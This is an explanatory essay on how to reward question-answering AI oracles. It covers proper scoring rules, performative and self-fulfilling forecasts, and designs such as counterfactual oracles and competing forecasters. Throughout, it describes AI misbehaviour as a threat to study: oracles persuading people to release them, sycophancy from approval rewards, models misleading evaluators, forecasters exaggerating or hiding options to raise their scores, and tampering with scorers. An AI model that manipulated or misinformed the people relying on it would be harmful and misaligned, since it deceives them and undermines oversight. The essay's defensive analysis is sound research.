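# Grading an AI's answers by the facts or by what the asker comes to believe

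## Two ways to score an answer

A question-answering AI, or oracle, is a system whose only output is answers to questions. A person (the asker) asks a question, reads the answer and decides what to do about it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name, according to *Oracle AI*, an entry in the LessWrong forum's encyclopedia. The design appealed to people who worried about AI systems much more capable than humans, because nobody knew how to give such a system goals that it could safely pursue on its own. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) found considerable difficulties even with a system that only answers questions, but cautiously concluded that it would probably be safer than one free to act.

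In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) pointed out that even if engineers perfectly sealed every other channel, an AI could still affect the world through the answers people read. In their deliberately pessimistic model, at least one possible answer would persuade someone to release the AI, and an AI that gets its highest reward on release will give that answer. An oracle's safety therefore depends heavily on what its trainers reward. They can reward an answer for matching the facts or for leaving the asker with accurate beliefs.

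### Paying a forecaster to be honest

The simplest case is a yes-or-no question about the future, with a probability as the answer. Write $p$ for the reported probability, and let $y$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Two standard formulas turn the pair into a score, with higher scores being better:

$$S_{\text{log}}(p,y) = y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)$$

$$S_{\text{quad}}(p,y) = -(p-y)^2$$

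The quadratic rule goes back to Brier in 1950 and the logarithmic rule at least to Good in 1952, according to *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005). Both are proper scoring rules, meaning a forecaster gets the highest expected score by reporting the probability it believes. If $S(p,q)$ is the expected score of report $p$ when the forecaster believes $q$, then $S(q,q) \ge S(p,q)$ for every $p$. The rule is strictly proper if every report other than $q$ has a lower expected score.

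If a forecaster believes rain is 70% likely, its expected score for any report is 0.7 times the score if it rains plus 0.3 times the score if it stays dry. The last column of the table adds a linear rule, which gives a score of $p$ if the event happens and $1-p$ if it does not.

| Report | Quadratic | Logarithmic | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.250 | −0.693 | 0.50 |
| 60% | −0.220 | −0.632 | 0.54 |
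| **70%** | **−0.210** | **−0.611** | 0.58 |
| 80% | −0.220 | −0.639 | 0.62 |
| 90% | −0.250 | −0.765 | 0.66 |
| 100% | −0.300 | −∞ | **0.70** |

Under the quadratic rule, the expected score is $-0.21-(p-0.7)^2$, so reporting a probability above or below 70% lowers it by the square of the difference. Under the linear rule, the forecaster gets the best expected score by announcing certainty, even though the rule looks just as sensible at first. Gneiting and Raftery describe its counterpart for continuous quantities as intuitively appealing but improper.

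Scoring rules of this kind reward calibration, which is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster gives claims a 70% probability, about 70% of them turn out true. A common measure, expected calibration error, sorts forecasts into ten bins by stated probability, then averages the gap between the mean forecast and the observed frequency in each bin, weighted by bin size. A proper rule also rewards telling likely events from unlikely ones, which a forecaster can fail to do while being perfectly calibrated. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, tested language models on 965 questions about news events, of which 28.5% resolved to yes. A forecaster who said 28.5% every time would be perfectly calibrated on that set but would help nobody. Its average quadratic penalty would be 0.204, compared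 with 0.186 for the untrained model and 0.165 for the same model after training with the logarithmic rule.

A proper scoring rule determines which forecasts score best, but it doesn't guarantee that training will produce them. Turtel and colleagues trained one model under five strictly proper rules, using the same data and number of steps each time. The model's calibration error was 0.110 before training. Afterward it ranged from 0.043 under the logarithmic rule to 0.095 under a rule that puts most of its weight on forecasts near 50%.

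The argument assumes that the 0.7 stays the same in every row of the table. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) make this assumption explicit in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. Propriety guarantees honesty only if the report does not change the outcome, and a published forecast of a share price may well move the price. In training, developers can meet this condition by using questions whose outcomes are already settled, so that no forecast can change them. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) rewarded a language model with the logarithmic score on 5,120 such questions and hid from it everything published after the forecast date. On 293 separate questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the average quadratic penalty fell from 0.247 to 0.179. Turtel and colleagues did not test what happens once people read such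 forecasts and the results feed back into training.

### The two objectives, and a third

Let $r$ be the probability that the AI reports, and $b$ the probability that the asker holds after reading the answer. The two objectives then differ by one letter:

$$\text{world-graded: } S(r,y) \qquad\qquad \text{belief-graded: } S(b,y)$$

A world-graded objective computes the reward from the answer and the facts alone. A belief-graded objective replaces the answer with the asker's resulting beliefs, which the trainers have to measure by asking them for a number or, as Armstrong once proposed, by giving them an exam.

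Suppose the AI's own probability is 70% and it writes "70%", but the asker takes this to mean "it's going to happen" and ends up believing 90%. The world-graded AI expects a score of −0.21, the best it can do. The belief-graded AI expects −0.25, and it can gain 0.04 by finding words that leave the asker at 70%. A clearer explanation might do that, but so might a false report of 50%, if this asker reliably adds twenty points to whatever number the AI gives. The scoring rule still rewards accuracy, but now it is the accuracy of the asker's belief, which the AI may or may not need an honest answer to achieve.

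Both formulas contain $y$, so both need an answer key. For forecasts the key arrives with time. For questions of settled fact, trainers can use a stored list of correct answers, and the reward need not involve a stated probability at all. The usual reward for training models to reason pays 1 for a match with the key and 0 otherwise. As Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, this encourages confident guessing, since a lucky guess earns as much as knowledge and an admission of ignorance earns as little as an error. Their remedy has the model state a confidence $q$ along with its answer. With $c$ equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward becomes

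$$R = c-(q-c)^2$$

If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the best confidence to state is $p$, which gives an expected reward of $p^2$. Because $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. The logarithmic rule can favor a wrong answer instead. Added to the same 0-or-1 reward, it gives a coin-flip answer with honest 50% confidence an expected −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence scores 0. On a set of multi-step factual questions, Damani and colleagues found that the quadratic version cut calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 compared with plain right-or-wrong training, with little change in accuracy (62.1% against 63.0%).

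Machine-checked proofs are also world-graded. A proof checker is a program that verifies each step of a formal argument, and its result does not depend on whether anyone finds the argument persuasive or can follow it. The assumption that reading an answer doesn't affect the outcome is safest in mathematics, because reading a proof cannot make a theorem true.

Answer keys also have faults, and errors in the key affect either objective. Damani and colleagues counted an answer to those factual questions as correct only if it matched the key character for character. *Future-as-Label* used another language model to determine what had happened from later news reports.

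An approval-graded objective computes the reward from how good the asker, or a hired rater, thinks the answer is, so it needs no answer key. A careful rater may look up the facts first, but the objective doesn't require it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists "are the answers correct" and "do users like them" as separate considerations in choosing rewards. It also describes a GPT-4o update that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. OpenAI believes the added reward helped make the model flatter people, and it withdrew the update within days.

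Human approval is a noisy measure of whether an answer is true, and how noisy depends on whom the trainers ask and how. Approval and accuracy can diverge even without flattery. In the experiments of *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), training on human approval raised approval of the model's programs by 14.3% but hardly raised their correctness, while evaluators' error rate in judging the programs rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large collections of human ratings and found that raters only modestly favoured the more agreeable response, often most strongly where agreement was appropriate. For moral and interpersonal claims that deserved correction, the results varied by collection, with the more agreeable response having a 23-point advantage in one and a 2-point disadvantage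 in another.

### What counts as an incentive to influence

An influence incentive is extra reward that an AI can gain by changing the asker or the world instead of describing the world. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) explains informally that a system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour increases the system's reward in training. The term doesn't imply any intention, and a system can have such an incentive without ever learning to exploit it.

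*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) gives a usable test, developed for software that picks posts for a social media feed. The software has an incentive to control a user's opinions if the posts change those opinions and the changed opinions affect the software's objective. Any useful oracle meets the first condition, since people ask questions in order to change their minds. A belief-graded objective meets the second because $b$ is in the formula, and an approval-graded one meets it too. A world-graded objective doesn't include the asker's opinion, which is why it has a reputation for safety. But the opinion can still affect the objective if the asker acts on the answer and the action changes $y$, so the use of the system matters as well as the formula. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) applies a similar analysis,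 based on diagrams of what affects what, to separate the uses of question-answering systems that create bad incentives from those that do not.

### Armstrong's dilemma

Stuart Armstrong set out the choice between the objectives in the comments on a 2015 post, *Oracle AI: Human beliefs vs human values*. He wrote that oracles may mislead people in pursuit of their goals, and that most remedies take one of two forms. Some require strict accuracy, but the answer may then be useless to a human reader, for instance because it gives the position of atoms. Others measure how people react to the answer, which brings back the risk of social engineering (manipulating the people in charge).

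The atoms are an extreme case of a gap in $S(r,y)$, which doesn't measure whether the asker can understand the answer. If someone asks whether a bridge will hold, a list of coordinates is a correct answer as long as a physicist with unlimited time could work out the result from it. A grader that checks only correctness would not score "no, the north pier is cracked" any higher.

Armstrong's own suggestion was a belief-graded objective: the oracle should make human beliefs on the question as accurate as possible while leaving human values unchanged, or nearly so. He presented it as a partial fix for a sealed oracle answering a single question, with many other constraints still to add. Readers in the discussion doubted that anyone could separate beliefs from values cleanly enough to program the distinction. One asked what would stop such an oracle from repeating its programmers' ideology. That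 worry also applies to a world-graded objective, since someone has to write or choose the answer key.

In this dilemma, grading an answer strictly for accuracy is assumed to be clumsy but free of manipulation, and grading it by what the asker comes to believe is assumed to be useful but dangerous. Neither assumption is obvious. It is unclear whether grading only the match between answer and facts removes the incentive to influence the asker, and what is lost by not checking whether the asker understood.

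## When a forecast changes what it forecasts

People's reactions to an answer sometimes change the outcome that a world-graded objective checks. If a newspaper forecasts that a bank will fail, readers may withdraw their savings, and the bank may fail because of the forecast. In 2020 Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt named this performative prediction, in which a prediction changes the probability of what it predicts. A forecast can also make its outcome less likely, as when a forecast of heavy traffic sends drivers down another road.

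Economists worried about this problem long before anyone proposed an AI oracle. In a 1928 thesis, Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible, because people can react to a forecast in ways that make it false. In 1954, Simon and, separately, Grunberg and Modigliani proved that accurate forecasts can exist even when people react to them, as Perdomo (2025) recounts in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*. They did not show how to find such a forecast.

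For a yes-or-no question, let $f(p)$ be the probability of "yes" once people have read a forecast of $p$ and reacted. A forecast is a fixed point if $f(p)=p$, meaning it is still accurate after the reaction. Oesterheld and colleagues use fixed points as their standard of honesty, since readers can't rely on a forecast that its own publication makes inaccurate. But the forecaster's expected score, $S(p,f(p))$, depends on the forecast both directly and through people's reaction to it. A forecast that maximizes this score is called performatively optimal, and it need not be a fixed point.

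If $f$ has no jumps, at least one fixed point exists. If any change in $p$ also changes $f(p)$ by a smaller amount, there is exactly one. If $f$ has a jump, there may be none. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a stylized example in which every forecast officials could publish about an epidemic is wrong. A forecast above 50% leads them to order social distancing, which prevents the epidemic. A lower forecast leads them to do nothing, and the epidemic comes.

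### The best-scoring forecast

Suppose that $f(p)=0.6+0.4(p-0.6)$. Each extra point in the forecast adds 0.4 points to the real probability, and the only fixed point is 60%. The quadratic penalty from the previous section then has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}(p-y)^2=\underbrace{(p-f(p))^2}_{\text{inaccuracy}}+\underbrace{f(p)\,(1-f(p))}_{\text{unpredictability}}$$

The inaccuracy is the gap between the forecast and the real probability. The unpredictability would remain even for a perfect forecaster, and it is largest when the event has a 50% chance of happening. The scores below use Oesterheld and colleagues' version of the quadratic rule, which is 1 minus twice this penalty and ranks forecasts in the same order.

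| Forecast | Probability afterward | Inaccuracy | Unpredictability | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 56% | 0.0036 | 0.2464 | 0.500 |
| 60% (honest) | 60% | 0 | 0.2400 | 0.520 |
| 70% | 64% | 0.0036 | 0.2304 | 0.532 |
| **80%** | 68% | 0.0144 | 0.2176 | **0.536** |
| 90% | 72% | 0.0324 | 0.2016 | 0.532 |
| 100% | 76% | 0.0576 | 0.1824 | 0.520 |

The best-scoring forecast is 80%, although the event's real probability after that forecast is only 68%. The exaggeration makes the forecast less accurate, but it also pushes the event closer to certainty, where forecasting is easier. Even saying that the event will certainly happen scores as well as the honest forecast.

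The same thing happens near almost any fixed point. Raising the forecast from 60% to 61% makes it wrong by 0.6 percentage points, which adds 0.000036 to the expected penalty, but it also makes the event more predictable, which reduces the penalty by 0.000816. The penalty for a small misreport grows with the square of its size, while the benefit of changing the event's probability grows in direct proportion, so the benefit is larger when the misreport is small enough. The exceptions are points where the forecast has no effect or where a slightly different probability would be no easier to forecast, such as 50% under the quadratic rule. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if $f$ is drawn at random from a suitably smooth family, the chance that the best-scoring forecast is a fixed point is zero, leaving aside forecasts of exactly 0% or 100%. This holds for every twice-differentiable strictly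 proper rule.

They also bound the error. Let $G(p)=S(p,p)$ be the expected score of a forecaster who honestly reports $p$. For two outcomes, the best-scoring forecast satisfies

$$|p-f(p)|\le\frac{|f'(p)|\,|G'(p)|}{G''(p)}$$

The numerator multiplies the forecast's influence by the gain from a more predictable event. The denominator measures how sharply the rule penalizes misreports. For the quadratic rule, the bound is $|f'(p)|\times|p-0.5|$. In the example, that is 0.4 times 0.3, or 12 points, which equals the gap between 80% and 68%.

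### Repairing the rule

For yes-or-no questions, the bound suggests choosing a rule that makes $G'$ small compared with $G''$. Oesterheld and colleagues use an exponential rule with $G'(p)=e^{Kp}$. The error is then at most the influence divided by $K$, so a large enough $K$ brings the best forecast arbitrarily close to an honest one.

The drawback is that the stakes become very uneven. Keeping the error below one point when the influence is 0.4 requires $K=40$. The penalty for a small misreport near two-thirds is then almost 800 times the penalty for the same misreport near one-half. A human expert might have millions of dollars at stake on one question and a few cents on another, and an AI trained this way might forecast badly around 50% because errors there hardly count. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee has this defect, which worsens exponentially as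 the permitted error shrinks.

With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. A forecast of one probability can only move up or down, but a forecast over three outcomes can also shift among forecasts that would all earn the same score if they were honest. For any proper rule, Oesterheld and colleagues construct a public reaction that lets a forecaster raise the expected score by misreporting in this way. The unavoidable error in their proof is only about 0.013 times the influence when the influence is weak, so their theorem doesn't imply that errors must be large.

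A simulation estimated typical errors for forecasts over five outcomes, scored with the quadratic rule. It generated 1,000 random linear reactions by the public and found the best-scoring forecast for 948 of them within its two-minute limit. On average, that forecast was 0.100 away from the resulting probabilities, about the distance produced by wrongly moving seven percentage points of probability from one outcome to another. The middle half of the distances fell between 0.042 and 0.138. Stronger influence was only loosely associated with larger errors (a correlation of 0.31). The simulated forecasters knew exactly how the public would react and optimized against it, so the figures measure the incentive to give inaccurate forecasts, not how often a real system would act on it.

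Another approach is to punish misreports directly. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) adds audits whose expected cost rises with the gap between the forecast and the event's original probability $p_0$. In the paper's drift model, the probability moves a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from $p_0$ toward the forecast. No strictly proper rule then makes honesty the best policy for any $p_0$ strictly between 0 and 1 except 50%, however expensive the audits are. Audits also charge very little for very small lies, so some exaggeration always pays. If the expected audit cost is $\tfrac{k}{2}(p-p_0)^2$ and the rule is quadratic, the best forecast is

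$$p_0+\frac{\alpha(2p_0-1)}{k+2-4\alpha}$$

as long as the denominator is positive and the result lies between 0 and 1. Without audits, $\alpha=0.4$ and $p_0=0.6$ give 80% again. Setting $k=2$ brings the best forecast down to 63.3%, and bringing it down to 61% takes $k=7.6$. Severe audits therefore work well enough in practice, if anyone can carry them out.

Chan also models reversion, in which a confident forecast makes the outcome less certain. For instance, some supporters may stay home when their candidate looks sure to win. A forecaster does best here by understating its confidence. The model also shows that honesty has more than one reasonable definition. Chan counts a forecaster as honest if it reports the original probability, but announcing 80% in this model lowers the real probability to 69%, so the honest forecast is no longer accurate.

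Chan proposes paying the forecaster a fixed amount whatever happens, so that the audit is the only remaining incentive. Honesty is then optimal because misreporting can no longer raise the payment. But the auditor needs an independent way to judge the true probability, and a wrong forecast may look as plausible as a right one. Chan adds that it's unclear how to impose an audit cost on an algorithm.

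### Honest forecasts can still choose the future

Even if a rule made every forecast honest, the forecaster could still have a choice. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The probability of a run after a forecast of $p$ is

$$f(p)=p-1.5\,(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9)$$

This function has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. The AI can truthfully forecast either a probable run or a probable escape, because readers' reactions will make either forecast accurate. Under the quadratic rule, forecasts of 10% and 90% both score 0.82, while 60% scores 0.52. The AI therefore has a reason to avoid forecasting 60%, but the rule doesn't reward it for choosing the forecast that makes the bank likely to survive.

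No proper rule removes this preference for extremes. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under any strictly proper rule, a fixed point that lies between others never scores best, so on a yes-or-no question the best-scoring one is always the lowest or the highest. The exponential rule also breaks the tie. If $G$ rises with the forecast probability of a run, the 90% future scores far better. If the designers swap the labels "run" and "no run," the 10% future does, so their choice of labels can decide what happens to the bank.

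The quadratic rule makes matters worse if forecasts don't have to be honest. On the same curve, the highest-scoring forecast is that a run is certain. That forecast makes a run 94.6% likely and scores 0.892. The best optimistic forecast, which puts the chance of a run at about 3%, scores only 0.844.

This matters for proposals to make AI safe by limiting it to prediction. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes a "Scientist AI" without goals of its own, acknowledges that even a purely predictive system might be free to choose which self-fulfilling prophecy to provide. If readers refuse to act on forecasts of disaster, the system has an incentive to look for predictable futures that seem good to those readers, according to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023). Those futures may not actually be good, and even a forecast that looks bad can come true if it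 is in each person's interest to act on it. Two proposals from 2026 try to take the choice away from the predictor. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) has it answer with a set of values instead of picking one, and in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) a separate program chooses among the self-fulfilling forecasts by explicit, audited criteria.

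A preference for predictable futures isn't always harmful, and Perdomo gives a reason to want some steering. Perdomo proves that, however people react, a forecaster can efficiently learn randomized forecasts that match the outcomes on average, even within many subgroups. Such forecasts can still have the worst possible average error. Suppose people always make a forecast come true, so that the event's probability $f(p)$ equals the forecast $p$. Forecasts of 0%, 50% and 100% are then all perfectly calibrated, but only 0% and 100% tell people what will happen. Whether that certainty is an improvement depends on whether the event is a recovery or a bank run, which doesn't affect the score.

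### Easier questions

A forecaster can also gain by steering people toward questions that are easier to answer. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from Othman and Sandholm in which a decision maker must choose between two actions, the first of which succeeds half the time and the second a quarter of the time. The decision maker asks for a forecast of each and takes the action with the higher forecast. An honest forecaster reports 50% and 25%, the decision maker takes the better action, and the expected score is −0.25 on the previous section's scale. If the forecaster instead reports 20% and 25%, the decision maker takes the worse action and the expected score improves to −0.19.

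The lie halves the chance of success, but the obvious way to catch a dishonest forecaster, checking its past forecasts against outcomes, would not reveal it. The forecast for the chosen action was exactly right, and nobody tried the other action, so the false forecast about it was never tested.

Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules cannot guarantee correct forecasts across all the ways in which people might respond. One of their repairs scores only the inaccuracy and leaves out the unpredictability. In the table above, 60% would then be the best forecast. In the bank example, all three fixed points would tie, so the AI would gain nothing by steering people toward one future over another. But the trainers have to estimate the inaccuracy from repeated outcomes, at least two for each action taken, and a bank can't fail twice under the same conditions. The repair also doesn't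 penalize lies about the action nobody took. Other designs have forecasters compete for a fixed total reward, as in *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), or have the AI predict what would happen if nobody read the answer.

In Abram Demski's 2019 short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, characters argue about how a powerful prediction machine will behave. An intern points out that several forecasts may each come true if announced, so the machine will have to choose among them somehow. If its trainers reward long-run accuracy, it might do even better by making the world more predictable, a concern that *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* also raises. An engineer suggests almost the reverse, because traders in a prediction market earn money by improving on the current forecast, and a trader who can cause surprises profits when the world is harder for everyone else to predict. Demski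 regarded this as speculation, but it does show that the direction of the incentive depends on whether the reward is for accuracy or for being more accurate than others.

### What training settles on

The forecasts described so far are the ones that would score best, but training may never find them. Suppose a developer publishes the 80% forecast from the first example, observes the event 68% of the time, and trains the model to match that frequency. The next forecast is 68%, and the event then happens 63.2% of the time. Further rounds give forecasts of 63.2%, 61.3% and 60.5%, approaching the honest 60%.

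Each round finds the forecast that would have matched the observed outcomes, without comparing the outcomes that different forecasts would have caused. Oesterheld and colleagues explain that standard gradient training on observed outcomes works the same way, because it adjusts the forecast while holding the outcome constant. Reinforcement learning usually does compare the outcomes of different forecasts. A system that tries many forecasts, records the average score of each and repeats the best will settle on 80%. Two developers could therefore use the same scoring rule and data source but get different forecasters because they used different training methods.

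Perdomo, Zrnic and their coauthors proved in 2020 that retraining converges to a single fixed point if the model's influence is weak enough compared with the curvature of the loss. For the quadratic rule, this means that $f$ must have a slope below 1 everywhere. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), convergence is not guaranteed if any of the theorem's assumptions fails. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that the general problem of finding a stable model is PPAD-hard just past the threshold. It belongs with a family of problems that certainly have solutions but that nobody knows how to solve efficiently in general.

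The bank example doesn't meet the condition, because the slope at 60% is 1.225. Retraining moves the forecast away from that point. A first forecast of 55% falls to 10%, and a first forecast of 65% rises to 90%. Whether the bank is likely to survive therefore depends on where training started, not on which outcome would improve the score. Oesterheld and colleagues consider this safer than a forecaster that chooses the outcome that improves its score.

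Where no fixed point exists, simple retraining can cycle without settling. In the epidemic example, a forecast of 0% leads to an epidemic, so the next forecast is 100%, which prevents one, and so on. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) offers a solution using no-regret algorithms, whose average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. If the developer saves the models such an algorithm produces and picks one at random for each forecast, no single replacement would have done noticeably better on the resulting data, however people react.

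Such a mixture can be stable without being honest. In the epidemic example, it could alternate between forecasts just above and just below 50%. The epidemic would come about half the time, so the forecasts would be right on average, but each would be off by about 50 points. Oesterheld and colleagues use a stricter test, in which the competing forecaster sees each published forecast before making its own. They prove that a system passes only if its average error shrinks toward zero.

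Hardt (2026) shows in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* that retraining can also cope with very strong influence. His example is a video platform that predicts how long people will watch each video and displays the videos with high predictions more prominently. Average watch time is then $s+\beta p$, where $s$ reflects the video's quality, $p$ is the prediction and $\beta$ is the platform's influence. If training penalizes large predictions with a weight $\delta$, each round gives

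$$p_{\text{next}}=\frac{s+\beta p}{1+\delta}$$

This converges whenever $|\beta|$ is less than $1+\delta$. With $\beta=3$ and $\delta=6$, the prediction settles at $s/4$, which ranks the videos correctly by quality. But the penalty that stabilizes training also makes the forecasts wrong, because the actual watch time is $1.75s$, seven times the prediction. Hardt shows how to recover both $s$ and $\beta$ from two successive rounds of retraining, so a developer could correct for this if the influence stays constant.

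The incentive to influence outcomes can also return when developers choose between training methods, a step not usually thought of as training. If they keep the method whose deployed models score best, they are comparing the outcomes that different forecasts caused. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that adding an outer loop that adjusts the learning process could lead a system to improve its performance by changing its own future inputs. For this reason, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* requires consequence-invariant training, in which the effects of released answers never serve as a reward or as a basis for selection. The requirement forbids even choosing among saved versions of a model by their accuracy after deployment.

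Users can supply the missing optimization themselves. In a comment on John_Maxwell's *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic* (2019), Demski imagines someone who keeps asking the machine what they will do next and tends to follow its predictions. The person becomes a little more predictable, the machine learns the new pattern, and the person's behavior grows more regular still, though nobody designed the machine to do this. In a follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, John_Maxwell describes operators who accidentally find a fixed point by repeatedly putting the same question to a machine that has access to its previous answer, until the answer stops changing.

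The discussion under the first post also covers models trained only on past events that their forecasts couldn't have affected. Lukas Finnveden argued that if forecasts do affect the training data, gradient descent will eventually favor models that look for fixed points, because their predictions come true. John_Maxwell disagreed, arguing that gradient descent only fits the examples in its dataset. Finnveden accepted that a model trained on unaffected data and then frozen probably wouldn't behave this way. Such a model's answers to new questions still depend on how it generalizes, and Oesterheld and colleagues warn that it may optimize something other than what its training rewarded.

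## Designs that remove the reward for influence

An AI can gain from influencing people only if its reward depends on something its answers can change. Four designs try to break that dependence. The first scores only answers that nobody reads. In the second, forecasters compete for a fixed total reward, so a more predictable world helps none of them. The third trains an AI on a record its answers cannot change, and the fourth limits the questions people may ask.

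### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke call their first design a counterfactual oracle. The AI writes an answer, and a random draw decides what happens to it. Usually the system pays the AI nothing, shuts it down and only then shows the answer to the asker. Occasionally there is an erasure instead. The system then hides the answer from everyone for good, and an automatic scorer waits for the outcome and pays the AI under a proper scoring rule. With $I_E$ equal to 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, the reward is

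$$R = I_E \, S(r,y)$$

The AI can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, and an unread answer cannot change the outcome. The usual proof that honest reporting is optimal therefore applies again, and the best report is the event's probability if the answer stays hidden. A self-fulfilling forecast earns nothing extra, and neither does a message that persuades someone to release the AI, because the AI has already received a reward of zero by the time anyone reads its answer.

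The proof assumes that the AI cannot tamper with the scorer and that it seeks only the reward for the current question. The first assumption is hard to check, because anyone who inspected the hidden answers for signs of tampering would have to read them, which would again give the AI a reader to influence.

Training is also slow. At an erasure rate of 1%, 10,000 questions give about 100 scored answers, which the askers never see. People read the other 9,900 answers, but developers don't train on them. To collect 5,120 scored forecasts, the number used to train the model in *Future-as-Label*, developers would need 512,000 questions and would have to wait for the outcome of each erased one. A higher erasure rate would speed this up but would leave more people without answers.

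Each of the 100 scored answers is also about a world in which nobody read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate the difference with a small neural network that learned to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Without a published forecast, the companies earn 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If a forecast is published, the company earns 70% of that profit plus 60% of the forecast. When the network trained only on erased episodes, its error fell to zero on unread forecasts but not on published ones. For a company that would otherwise earn 6, the trained network forecasts 6, and publication raises the profit to 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would have been accurate if published, since $0.7\times6+0.6\times10.5=10.5$.

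In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, Jobst Heitzig objects that askers know from the start that they will read the answer, so a forecast that assumes they won't describes the wrong world. One reply is that a world where nobody reads the answer is often a useful baseline. A government deciding whether to act on an epidemic can learn a lot from a forecast of what will happen if nobody hears the warning. But the baseline has to include the events that the asker cares about. As Armstrong and O'Rourke point out, the question "will this medical treatment work" gets a useful answer only if doctors still test the treatment when the forecast is erased unread.

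People can also undo the erasure by accident. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes expect operators who lose an answer to ask again in different words. If they act on the second answer, the AI will have influenced the outcome used to score the first.

A second oracle causes the same problem even if nobody repeats a question. Rubi and Johannes give the example of two companies that each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each AI forecasts what will happen if its own answer stays hidden but people read its rival's. Suppose two such oracles forecast the earnings of the company that would otherwise earn 6, and investors respond to whichever forecast they see. The best answer for each is 4.2 plus 0.6 times the other's forecast. Both conditions hold only when each forecast is 10.5, the self-fulfilling figure that erasure was supposed to rule out.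 Training the oracles to forecast for a world without oracles would solve this, but Rubi and Johannes know of no way to do it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose a low-bandwidth oracle. People read every answer, but the AI must choose from a short list that its designers consider safe, such as yes and no. This limits how the AI can influence its readers but doesn't remove the reward for influencing them. If announcing that a share price will rise makes it rise, the AI is still rewarded for announcing it. Combining oracles can defeat the restriction. Two that each choose from 32 safe messages can jointly produce 1,024 combinations, some of which may be dangerous. The design does let people ask questions that no automatic scorer could judge. For example, a funder could pay for the research project that the AI recommends and for another picked at random, then reward the AI according to how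 much better its choice turned out.

### Forecasters in competition

A forecaster can avoid some of these problems by predicting the outcome of each possible response. In the epidemic example, any forecast of a single outcome was wrong because officials reacted to it. Boeken and colleagues show that a conditional forecast solves this. "An epidemic if officials do nothing, no epidemic if they order distancing" is correct whatever the officials decide, because the forecast affects the outcome through their reaction, which the conditional forecast already takes into account.

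The forecaster can still influence which action people choose. In the previous section, a forecaster improved its score by hiding the better of two actions. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no symmetric scoring rule for a single forecaster prevents this when the decision maker always takes the action with the best forecast. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so nobody has to write down which ones are good. Earlier workarounds had drawbacks. The decision maker could reward the forecaster according to how well things turned out, but this requires a full statement of what the decision maker values. Alternatively, the decision maker could choose at random, with some chance of taking each action, including disastrous ones.

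Rubi Hudson's solution in *Joint Scoring Rules* is to score at least two forecasters against each other. If $p_i$ is forecaster $i$'s prediction for the action taken and $s$ is an ordinary strictly proper rule, the score is

$$S_i = s(p_i,y)-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}s(p_j,y)$$

The forecasters' scores add up to zero. An easily predictable action raises everyone's ordinary score by the same amount, and the subtraction that makes the scores add up to zero cancels this gain. The decision maker also follows an "optimistic" rule: believe the most favorable forecast for each action, then take the action that looks best.

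The table applies this with the quadratic rule to two actions that succeed 50% and 25% of the time. Forecasters A and B both honestly report 25% for the worse action.

| Forecasts for the better action | Action taken | A's expected score | B's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say 50% | Better | 0 | 0 |
| A says 20%, B says 50% | Better | −0.09 | +0.09 |
| Both say 20% | Worse | 0 | 0 |

If A and B both give the better action a 20% chance of success, the decision maker won't choose it. But either one could then switch to 50%, get that action chosen and gain 0.09 at the other's expense. Overstating the worse action doesn't benefit A either. If A claims that it will succeed 80% of the time, the decision maker chooses it, and A loses 0.3025 to an honest B.

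Hudson proves that this holds in general for two or more forecasters who know the true probabilities. In every equilibrium, where no forecaster can gain by changing only their own forecasts, the decision maker takes the best action and the forecasts for that action are honest. Hudson also proves that no other kind of symmetric rule achieves this, so developers are unlikely to get the same protection by accident.

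The guarantee is weaker for the rejected actions. Forecasts about these actions don't affect anyone's score, so forecasters have no reason to lie but lose nothing by making small errors. If the decision maker sometimes chooses at random among actions that seem acceptable, forecasters also do strictly better by being honest about those actions.

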